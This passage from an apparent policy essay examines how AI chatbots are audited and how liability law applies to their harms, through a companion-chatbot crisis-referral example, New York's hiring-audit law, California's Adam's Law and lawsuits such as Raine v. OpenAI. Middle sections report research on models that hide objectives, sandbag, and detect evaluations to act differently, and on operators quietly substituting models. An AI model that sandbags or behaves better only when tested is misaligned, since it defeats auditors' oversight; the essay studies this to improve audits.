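A state that can't afford many inspectors can require each operator to hire an outsider to check its work. An audit of the companion chatbot in the running example might go like this:

1. A law, a standard or a contract supplies the criteria, for example that the chatbot may miss at most one referral in 10,000.
2. The auditor and the operator agree on the scope: which version of the chatbot, which users, and whether to include the detector and the staff who read its alerts.
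3. The operator gives access, which may mean test accounts, internal records or the model's weights.
4. The auditor runs tests, such as sending despairing messages in many wordings and late in long conversations, and interviews staff.
5. The auditor compares the results with the criteria and writes up the findings, after letting the operator correct factual errors.
6. The directors get the full report, and the public usually gets a summary.
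7. The operator repairs the faults, and the auditor tests again.

An audit's criteria limit what it can achieve. An honest auditor will pass a bad chatbot if the criteria, like those in ISO/IEC 42001, only require the operator to meet its own target and that target is lax. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that safety audits work best against a defined set of expectations.

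Audit schemes can easily omit the step of fixing the problems they find. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) has the auditor recommend changes but leaves the firm to carry them out. New York City's law on hiring software, the best-studied legal requirement for AI audits, doesn't require any fixes.

### The firm, the model and the application

Mökander and colleagues divide auditing into three layers. A governance audit examines the developer's procedures, a model audit examines the model before anyone builds a product on it, and an application audit examines the finished product and continues after release.

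| Layer | What it might find in the running example | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | Nobody has the job of following up failed tests | A model that fails despite good procedures |
| Model | Referrals are rarer when the message is indirect | A system prompt that tells the chatbot to stay cheerful |
| Application | Referrals stop after 200 messages | The cause, if it lies in the model's training |

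The audit at each layer is supposed to inform the others. If a model audit finds trouble with indirect messages, the application's auditor knows to test for it, and failures found in the application are reported back to the developer.

The model layer is the hardest to audit because a model with no particular use has no obvious pass mark. Mökander and colleagues suggest testing it across many possible uses and for qualities that carry over to products, such as robustness to unexpected prompts. The benchmarks they recommended in 2023 are now far too easy, but their division of audits into three layers is still useful.

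They also considered auditing the procedures of firms that build applications, but decided it would be too difficult because there are so many such firms. This leaves a serious gap for companion chatbots. The operator's procedures determine whether anyone notices that referrals have stopped, and a developer may never hear about it even if its own procedures are excellent.

### What each kind of access reveals

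*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the model messages and read its answers. White-box access adds the weights and the model's internal activity. Outside-the-box access covers code, training data, documents and the firm's own test results.

An auditor can estimate a model's failure rate just by querying it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least this level of access, because the model's answers are concrete evidence about the system, while documents about it may be out of date.

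An auditor who has the model's weights can calculate, rather than guess, which wording is most likely to break a safeguard, and can train the model a little further to see whether a dangerous ability reappears. Internal records also save time. If they show that the operator already knows its detector misses teenage slang, the auditor can start there and ask why nobody fixed it.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 Anthropic experiment, suggests that auditors' success depends on how much access they have. The researchers trained a model to pursue the hidden aim of exploiting flaws in the scoring systems used to train chatbots. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found it, but the team that could only query the model didn't. Four teams is a very small sample, and the experiment can't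 separate the value of the weights from that of the data.

Deep access to a model doesn't guarantee a successful audit. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute had one team prepare five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. A second team couldn't reliably tell which ones. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the underperforming models' full performance, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't underperforming deliberately, so an auditor could have accused an innocent developer.

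I expect auditors can learn most of what they need to know about crisis referrals from test accounts and internal records. Access to the weights matters more when the concern is an ability the model might hide, such as helping with a cyberattack.

### New York City's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers in New York City that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different races and sexes. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is

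$$\frac{40/100}{50/100} = 0.8$$

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 between a group's selection rate and the highest group's rate suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to report the ratio but sets no minimum. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) turns the law into a list of audit criteria and adds checks on governance and risk assessment, because it treats these as prerequisites for a rigorous comparison.

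For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. The students couldn't tell which of the other employers had to comply with the law, so a missing report or notice doesn't show that an employer broke it. The paper calls this situation "null compliance."

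Employers could exempt themselves because the city's law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If an employer gives the software's score a weight of 40% and an interview 45%, the tool is not covered, though the same software might be covered at another company. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and the law has no formal procedure for challenging that decision.

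Employers also had a financial reason not to publish unfavorable audits. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published audit with a low ratio could help someone bring one. This may partly explain why nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for much longer. The city keeps no central collection, so they spent hundreds of hours going through careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the researchers saved permanent copies as they went.

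The audits themselves had serious weaknesses. Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and the gaps can hide a bad result. In an invented example, a tool advances 500 of 1,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.84. It also advances 100 of another 400 applicants who gave no sex. If all 400 were women, the true ratio would be

$$\frac{520/1400}{500/1000} \approx 0.74$$

That is an extreme assumption, but readers of the audit couldn't rule it out. Gerchick and colleagues found that, allowing for missing data, the audited tools could often be violating the four-fifths rule. Some audits also used test data instead of records of real applicants, or combined data in ways that readers couldn't disentangle.

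In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The city's consumer and worker protection department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations at the same companies (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026).

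The department relied on complaints and received two in two years. Applicants can hardly complain about software they don't know about, and those who tried might not have got through. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of test calls went to the wrong place and that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". Applicants most need an enforcer when employers haven't disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit, but the comptroller's announcement, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the department struggled most in those cases.

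The experience provides little evidence about whether a well-designed audit can improve an AI system, because so few employers are known to have had one. But it suggests that a law should define its scope by facts an outsider can check. Covering "any chatbot with more than 100,000 users in the state" is much safer than making coverage depend on how much weight a manager gives to a score. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend a public archive, which would have saved them most of those hundreds of hours.

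### Checking which model is in service

An audit of a chatbot can go out of date faster than an audit of hiring software, because the operator may switch to a cheaper model the day after the audit ends.

The most direct check uses a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, which changes if any part of the file does. The auditor records the hash of the weights during the audit and later compares it with the hash of the file in service. The auditor also needs confirmation that the server loaded that file, which some chips can provide by producing a signed record of what they are running. The hash also has to cover the system prompt, the detector and the software that routes each message to a model.

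An auditor who can't inspect the server can compare answers instead. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to do this:

1. The auditor sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the audited model, A, and to the live service, B, and collects several answers from each.
2. A formula scores how similar any two answers are.
3. The auditor averages the similarity of pairs from A, pairs from B and mixed pairs, and calculates

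$$D = \bar{s}_{AA} + \bar{s}_{BB} - 2\bar{s}_{AB}$$

4. The auditor shuffles the labels A and B many times to see how large $D$ gets by chance.

If both sources are the same model, a mixed pair should be as similar as any other pair. If all three averages are 0.80, $D$ is zero. If the mixed pairs average only 0.70, $D$ is 0.2, and the auditor checks whether shuffling ever produces a value that large.

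One method for detecting altered models had a median 77.4% chance of catching the alterations researchers tried, using an average of only ten answers per prompt. The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released. Some differences may have been harmless, but customers had no easy way of knowing about them.

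A dishonest operator could make detection much harder by sending only some requests to the substitute. If it diverts a share $\lambda$ of requests, $D$ is multiplied by $\lambda^2$. Diverting one request in ten would cut the 0.2 above to 0.002, which could easily be hard to tell from chance differences. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also found that tests based on text alone have difficulty detecting partial substitution.

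This method shows only that something has changed, as does the hourly monitor that Chauvin and colleagues devised. A sensible routine would be to run that monitor, compare full answers when it detects a change, and repeat the crisis-referral tests if the answers differ.

### When a finding expires

An audit report should specify what would make it invalid. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every finding list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one no longer holds. Its scheme would combine occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as a firm's safety culture, with extra reviews after major releases or incidents and continuous automated checks of the model's behaviour.

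In the running example, a finding that the chatbot misses about 20 referrals a month might depend on the model version, the system prompt, the detector and the typical conversation length. If the operator changed the detector, that finding would lapse until someone retested it, but a finding about staff training would remain valid. Tracking these dependencies takes more work than issuing a dated certificate, but it would remove the incentive to pass an audit with a cautious configuration and then loosen it.

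Adam's Law requires audits mainly on a fixed schedule. After the first audit, an operator needs another every two years. It also needs one before releasing a substantial modification, but only if its own risk assessment shows a greater risk to children. If the assessment misses an increase in risk, the operator can release the modification and wait until the next scheduled audit.

### Models that recognise a test

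Even if the audited model stays in service, it may behave differently when nobody is testing it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models could tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given one random example of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time and human volunteers would do so 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now old, and newer models are probably better at this.

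A model that recognises a test spoils an audit only if it then acts differently, and there is evidence that some models do. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, trained the o3 model to stop taking covert actions, such as hiding a mistake from its user. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across varied tests. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, the model took fewer covert actions if it believed it was being tested and more if it didn't. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model becoming better at spotting tests.

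Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some cases. An auditor would need white-box access to run that check. In early 2026, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 after a short preliminary test, because the model mentioned being evaluated so often that the results would have provided little evidence about its alignment.

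The effect on a failure rate can be large. Suppose a chatbot recognises a share $a$ of the auditor's messages as tests and always gives a referral in those cases. If its true failure rate is $r$, the auditor will measure

$$r_{\text{measured}} = (1-a)\,r$$

With $a = 80\%$ and a true rate of 0.1%, the measured rate is 0.02%, so the auditor would estimate 40 missed referrals a month when there are 200. The auditor could correct for this by dividing the measured rate by $1-a$, but usually cannot know $a$, because a model may notice that it is being tested without saying so.

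I doubt that the distortion is this large for crisis referrals, since a model is unlikely to respond differently to a despairing message because it looks artificial. I worry more about distortion in tests of whether a model will deceive its user or disable its monitoring, because those scenarios tend to be contrived. Auditors can make tests more realistic by replaying real conversations, with users' permission, or by questioning the live product from ordinary accounts. In a Lawfare interview, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss a related danger, the "Volkswagen problem", in which a company cheats on its evaluations.

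### AVERI's levels of assurance

Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy at OpenAI, launched the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). AVERI published *Frontier AI Auditing* the same month, with co-authors from many other organisations. Several of these organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, test models, so they might gain work if companies adopted the paper's proposal.

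Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm before its release, for instance if staff use it internally or someone steals it. Their list of risks covers misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects such as addiction and self-harm. Crisis referrals would therefore fall within a developer's audit, although the proposal is aimed at the most advanced developers, not the makers of small companion apps.

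They also propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mostly reports on a particular system. At the highest level, the auditor has checked enough to rule out any deception that would matter. They recommend the first level, which they describe as the best of current practice, for frontier developers in general. For the leading companies, they recommend the second level in the near term, which involves more confidential information and less trust in the company's statements. The third and fourth levels aren't yet feasible.

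The levels are useful because "independently audited" could otherwise mean anything from a week of test queries to a year inside the company. They also show the limits of current practice, because if even the second level is a goal for the future, today's audits can't rule out that a company is deliberately misleading its auditor.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a company for next year's contract has a reason to go easy on it. The best evidence of how much this matters is a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher.

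The researchers changed the audit system for a randomly selected group of factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had someone else repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers made the changes together, so it isn't clear which mattered most. A pollution reading is easier to repeat than a judgement about emotional dependence, but an AI regulator could copy most of this design for crisis-referral tests.

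Brundage and colleagues call for auditors to disclose their financial relationships, for standard contract terms that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and for waiting periods when people move between companies and auditors. They say alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors need urgent study. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that inspects the auditors of US public companies.

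Researchers who test a chatbot without the company's invitation risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats, because the terms of service may forbid attempts to get round safeguards, and safety tests often consist of such attempts. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours, which are legal protections for good-faith research and auditing, on condition that auditors follow established good practice. That condition is reasonable for a professional firm, but it could exclude a student or journalist who finds a dangerous failure by accident.

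### What Adam's Law requires of its auditors

California enacted two versions of the audit section in Adam's Law. One contains detailed rules on auditor independence and requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. The other, shorter version applies if a separate law on AI auditors, AB 1405, takes effect by 1 January 2027. Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 in September 2026, so the shorter version should apply.

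According to GovBuddy's copy of the law, the auditor reports whether the operator has set up and followed policies to comply with the law, and describes the tests the operator ran on its safeguards. The operator must provide all reasonably necessary documents, but it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The section doesn't entitle the auditor to query the model with its safeguards off or to see the weights. An auditor could open an ordinary account and send test messages, but the law doesn't expressly require any new tests. In Mökander and colleagues' terms, this is mainly a governance audit, of the operator rather than the developer.

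The operator sends the Attorney General a summary within 30 business days and posts a high-level summary online within 90 days. The Attorney General can obtain the full report "for cause", with redactions for trade secrets and privacy. Because the operator writes the Attorney General's summary, that summary may not contain enough information to show that there is cause to request the full report.

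The independence rules are now in AB 1405. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors can't evaluate their own work or have a financial interest that would compromise their judgement. They can't assign anyone to an audit who had a significant role at the company in the subject being audited within the past 12 months. Their reports must list the limits of the audit, including any gaps in access, and recommend remedies for each deficiency where appropriate. An auditor also can't punish employees who report its misconduct to the state.

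An earlier draft of California's law barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law only bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit. The operator still chooses and pays its auditor, which is the arrangement the Gujarat experiment replaced.

California has at least started to address what auditors should look for. Newsom signed a companion law, SB 813, on the same day. A State Assembly analysis of the bill described a new commission that would write standards and procedures for AI auditors and decide which of them qualify for a more official role as independent verification organisations.

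Existing operators with at least $500 million in annual revenue must have their first audit done by 1 January 2029, but auditors don't have to register until that day, and AB 1405's independence rules apply to registered auditors. If an operator hires an unregistered firm in 2028, the main safeguard is that Adam's Law calls for an "independent third-party auditor", a phrase the shorter version of the section doesn't explain. The legislature could close this gap by applying the independence rules to every audit under Adam's Law, whatever its date.

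## Liability for harm caused by outputs

A chatbot that passes its audit can still harm someone afterwards. Liability then shifts the cost of that harm from the victim to the firm. It suits randomly varying outputs better than an output rule does, because it makes the firm pay for harm instead of forbidding an answer. If an operator halves the number of crisis referrals its chatbot misses, it still breaks an absolute output rule every month, but it can expect to pay about half as much in damages.

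Liability also doesn't require anyone to list the dangerous outputs in advance. Charbel Habib, a Lebanese father, is suing OpenAI over the April 2026 suicide of his 15-year-old son, Mathias. He alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and romanticised the deaths of ancient Stoics, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). He told KQED that the words "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", the Greek term for it, came up 32 times in three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). A court can consider whether the product was unsafe even though no legislature would have put Stoic philosophy on a list of forbidden outputs.

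### Negligence, strict liability and defects

To win a negligence case, a claimant generally has to show that the firm owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable firm would have, and that this caused their loss. Under strict liability, a firm can owe damages however careful it was. *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the example of a company that uses dynamite.

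Product liability law covers defective goods. In the United States, a maker can be liable for a manufacturing defect, such as a crack in one bottle, a design defect, which affects every bottle, or a failure to warn about a danger. Claimants mostly argue that a chatbot's design was defective or its warnings were inadequate, because every user gets the same weights and the randomness in its answers is part of the design. They do so even though a terrible answer is a bit like the cracked bottle, in that most users get a better one.

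Product liability cases about design often involve a judgement much like the one in negligence, although lawyers call the liability strict. In California, a claimant can win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, the claimant can show that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

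### The Hand formula

Economists often describe reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 American case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a barge owner is negligent if the burden of a precaution, $B$, is less than the probability of an accident, $P$, multiplied by the loss, $L$:

$$B < PL$$

Suppose the companion chatbot in the running example misses 200 referrals a month, and one miss in a thousand leads to a loss of $10 million. The expected loss is

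$$200 \times \frac{1}{1000} \times \$10\text{ million} = \$2\text{ million a month}$$

A safeguard that costs $500,000 a month would halve the misses and so prevent $1 million of expected loss. An operator that leaves it out is negligent. If another safeguard also costs $500,000 but prevents only 20 more misses, it reduces expected loss by $200,000, and a reasonable operator can leave it out. All these values are invented, and a court would rarely have figures this exact.

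| Operator's expected monthly cost | Without the first safeguard | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Up to $2 million in damages | $500,000 for the safeguard |
| Strict liability | $2 million in damages | $500,000 for the safeguard and $1 million in damages |

The table assumes that every victim sues and that the courts make no mistakes. The negligence figure is a maximum because a careless operator may owe damages only for the harm the safeguard would have prevented.

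Under either rule, an operator that wants to minimise its costs buys the first safeguard but not the second, so strict liability doesn't make it any more careful here. Users and their families bear the remaining $1 million of harm each month under negligence, while the operator pays for it under strict liability.

The choice of liability rule affects how widely the operator offers the chatbot. Suppose the operator could launch in another country with the same number of crisis conversations, and would earn $600,000 a month there before paying for the safeguard or any damages. Under negligence, it launches, buys the safeguard and keeps $100,000 a month. Under strict liability, it would lose $900,000 a month, so it stays out, raises its price or turns away the riskiest users.

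If users would have gained less than $900,000 a month from the chatbot beyond what they paid for it, the launch would do more harm than good, and strict liability rightly prevents it. If they would have gained more, strict liability keeps a useful product off the market. Negligence law barely addresses the decision to launch, because courts usually consider whether a firm should have taken a precaution, not whether it should have served fewer people.

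### What the courts have looked at

***Moffatt v. Air Canada.*** In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounts for travel after a death in the family. It wrongly answered that passengers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation.

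The tribunal looked mainly at that one answer and hardly considered the chatbot's design, because Air Canada gave it no information about how the chatbot worked. The answer linked to the correct policy, but the tribunal didn't accept that a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. It also rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it shows how the law can impose liability without banning unreliable systems. Air Canada had to pay for one wrong answer but didn't have to guarantee that the chatbot would never give another.

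In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued for defamation in Georgia over a false ChatGPT output. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it invented an accusation that Walters had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) sets out the court's three independent grounds: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact, Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he hadn't shown any damage that the law would compensate.

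The court in Walters v. OpenAI considered the output together with the warnings around it. An expert for OpenAI testified that the output contained clear warnings and contradictions, according to the ABA Journal. Walters' lawyer argued that a prudent person wouldn't release a system that makes up false statements about people. Judge Tracie Cason replied that a publisher isn't negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes, and cited evidence that OpenAI led the industry in trying to reduce them.

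That reasoning allows a failure rate above zero, but it doesn't give chatbots general protection from defamation claims. As Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains, the first ground depended on what a reader in Riehl's position would have understood. An employer who got the same accusation in a shorter conversation, with no obvious contradictions, might well believe it. Outperforming the rest of the industry is also weaker evidence of care than the Hand formula would require, because the whole industry could be omitting a cheap precaution.

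Megan Garcia brought *Garcia v. Character Technologies* after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot on the Character.AI app. The company argued that software isn't a product. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed the product liability claims to continue where they arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

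Conway therefore looked at the app's design. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no court decided whether the app was defective.

Her distinction works well for a missing age check, which has nothing to do with ideas, but less well for a model's tendencies. If a developer's training method makes a chatbot agree with despairing users, the alleged design defect is a tendency to express certain ideas, and the conversations are the main evidence for it.

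Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their first amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The family could therefore win by showing that OpenAI was careless, even if the court rejects their argument that ChatGPT is a product.

In February 2026 a San Francisco court ordered that twelve such cases be coordinated, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 cases, according to Focal News. It also reports that OpenAI has argued in court filings that ChatGPT is a service. If the court agrees, the families would probably have to rely on negligence. That dispute was still open at the start of December, and no jury had yet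 considered the design, the warnings or the conversations in Raine.

A social media case suggests that a jury may accept the argument about design. In March 2026, Californian jurors found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. But an endless feed is easier to separate from the content it shows than a chatbot's personality is from what it says, so the families suing OpenAI may have a harder time.

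Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly for claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states also object to ChatGPT being described as "trustworthy and reliable". OpenAI benefited in Walters from having told users not to rely on its answers, and the states can contrast those warnings with its more confident claims elsewhere.

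### New Jersey's bill and the EU directive

New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would settle the argument over whether chatbots are products or services by classifying them as consumer products. It would cover general-purpose and customer-service chatbots as well as companion chatbots. The bill is based on the People-First Chatbot Bill, a model text from three advocacy groups. According to EPIC, one of those groups, an Assembly committee approved A5607 on 19 October 2026.

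The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, will apply a different kind of strict liability to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

| | New Jersey's A5607 | EU Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Before the Assembly Appropriations Committee | Due to apply from 9 December, through national laws |
| What the firm must pay for | Injury to a user from using the chatbot | Covered harm from a product that is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or than the law requires |
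| Who may have to pay | Developers, and businesses that distribute the chatbot or make it available | Mainly manufacturers, including firms that substantially modify a product, and importers |
| Whether reasonable care is a defence | No | No, but most countries will probably excuse a defect that nobody could have discovered at the time |

*New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) reports that A5607 would require providers to make sure that their chatbots don't injure users. Taken literally, this is stricter than the directive, because the user wouldn't have to show that anything was wrong with the design. The operator in the example would owe the remaining $1 million a month even with the best available safeguards. Another New Jersey bill, A5090, would fine generative AI platforms $20,000 for each failure to prevent specified harmful conduct, but would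 excuse a company that had made reasonable efforts. A5607 gives firms more reason than A5090 to invent better safeguards, but also more reason to leave New Jersey.

The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. A manufacturer remains responsible for defects caused by updates it controls, and for failing to provide updates needed to keep the product safe. If a new version of a chatbot starts missing referrals, the developer can't defend itself by showing that the version it launched was safe. A chatbot already on the market can also come under the new rules when its maker substantially modifies it.

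Claimants still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier:

- Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence. If the firm doesn't, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
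- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The firm can then try to disprove it.

The directive covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or damage to reputation, so it wouldn't have helped Moffatt or Walters.

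The directive's preamble creates a bigger uncertainty by excluding information from the definition of a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice considered a case in which an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader was injured. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the tip was advice. If a chatbot gave the same tip, the injured user would argue that the software was defective, while the developer would argue that the tip was information. European courts may therefore have to draw much the same line between design and expression as Conway did.

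In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume a causal link between a firm's carelessness and an AI system's output, and order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement. Someone whose loss falls outside the Product Liability Directive must therefore rely on national fault rules, without those aids to proof.

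### Liability or regulation?

Sarel (2023), in *Restraining ChatGPT*, uses four tests from the economist Steven Shavell to judge whether liability or regulation suits a risk better:

1. Who knows more about the risk? AI developers probably know more than regulators about the available precautions and their cost. This favours liability, which leaves the choice of precautions to them.
2. Can the firm pay for the harm? If it can't, it will worry too little about damages.
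3. Will anyone sue? Victims may not, if each loses only a little, the evidence disappears or nobody can tell who caused the harm.
4. Which costs less to run? Lawsuits usually cost less overall because they happen only after harm, while regulation imposes costs on careful firms too.

Sarel concludes that the first, second and fourth tests tend to favour liability for ChatGPT, and that the third favours it only if lawmakers can overcome the obstacles to suing. Sarel acknowledges that the conclusion on the second test depends on who the defendant is. It may hold for OpenAI, but it doesn't hold for a five-person company that runs a companion app on a rented model.

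The third test matters a lot in the running example. If a share $s$ of victims sue and win, a strictly liable operator saves only $s \times \$1$ million in damages by buying the $500,000 safeguard, so it won't buy it if fewer than half sue and win. Under negligence, an operator without the safeguard could owe $s \times \$2$ million, so it would buy the safeguard if more than a quarter sue and win. That advantage depends on the court learning that the safeguard existed and holding the operator liable for all the harm.

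Sarel also warns against assuming that liability and regulation always work better together. If following the rules protects firms from lawsuits, a firm that could cheaply do more to prevent harm has no reason to. Courts can avoid this problem by treating compliance as evidence of care, but not as a complete defence. A regulator may also do less because it expects lawsuits to deter harm.

### Proving that the chatbot caused the harm

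The Hand formula needs only an average, but a family in court has to prove what happened to one person. Suppose that among people whose referral the chatbot misses, two in a thousand would have come to serious harm anyway, and one in a thousand does so because of the miss. For any one victim, the probability that the chatbot's failure caused the harm is

$$\frac{1}{1+2} \approx 33\%$$

Civil courts usually require a claimant to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. On these figures, every family loses, and the operator pays nothing for the $2 million of harm its chatbot causes each month. If the probability were 60%, every family could win, and the operator would also pay for harm it hadn't caused.

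One solution is to make the operator pay in proportion to the probability that its miss caused the harm. The 200 misses are followed by an average of 0.6 tragedies a month, so paying a third of $10 million for each comes to $2 million a month. Some American courts do something similar when a doctor's mistake reduces a patient's chance of survival. But the court would need a reliable estimate of how much a referral helps, and two experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten.

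Causation should be easier to prove when the claim concerns what a chatbot said, not just what it left out. Adam Raine's family alleges that ChatGPT guided him in preparing his suicide and offered to help him write a note, according to ThePrint. A jury doesn't need statistics to connect such a conversation with a death, although OpenAI can still argue that other causes mattered more.

### Dividing the blame

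Several parties may have contributed to the same death. A developer's update might have made referrals rarer, the operator might have told the chatbot to stay cheerful, and the user might have found a way around a safeguard. According to ThePrint, the Raines' lawyer says OpenAI has blamed Adam for breaking its terms of use. Juries often reduce damages when an adult victim was careless, but it seems harsh to do so when the victim was a distressed 16-year-old. A safeguard for people in crisis also has to work when they aren't thinking clearly.

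Whether each defendant owes only its share or the whole loss can matter as much as the size of the shares. Suppose a jury sets the loss at $10 million and assigns 60% of the blame to the operator and 40% to the developer, but the operator has only $1 million. If each owes only its share, the family gets $5 million. If each is liable for the whole, as under the EU directive, the family gets all $10 million and the developer pays $9 million of it. Developers would then have good reason to check who is renting their models, but they might also refuse to supply small operators.

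Claims by people who never used the chatbot raise a further difficulty. A federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI, in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned.

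A Rhode Island bill described by AI Frontiers would make a developer pay damages to an injured non-user if the AI system's actions would count as negligent or intentional wrongdoing by a human, however careful the developer had been. The court would not have to examine how the developer trained the model. But a chatbot may talk to millions of people, while a human adviser sees a few hundred, so a developer could owe enormous sums even if its system makes errors no more often than a good professional. The SAFE AI Act, the draft bill in Congress, would also make developers liable for some harm to third parties.

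### Harms larger than the firm

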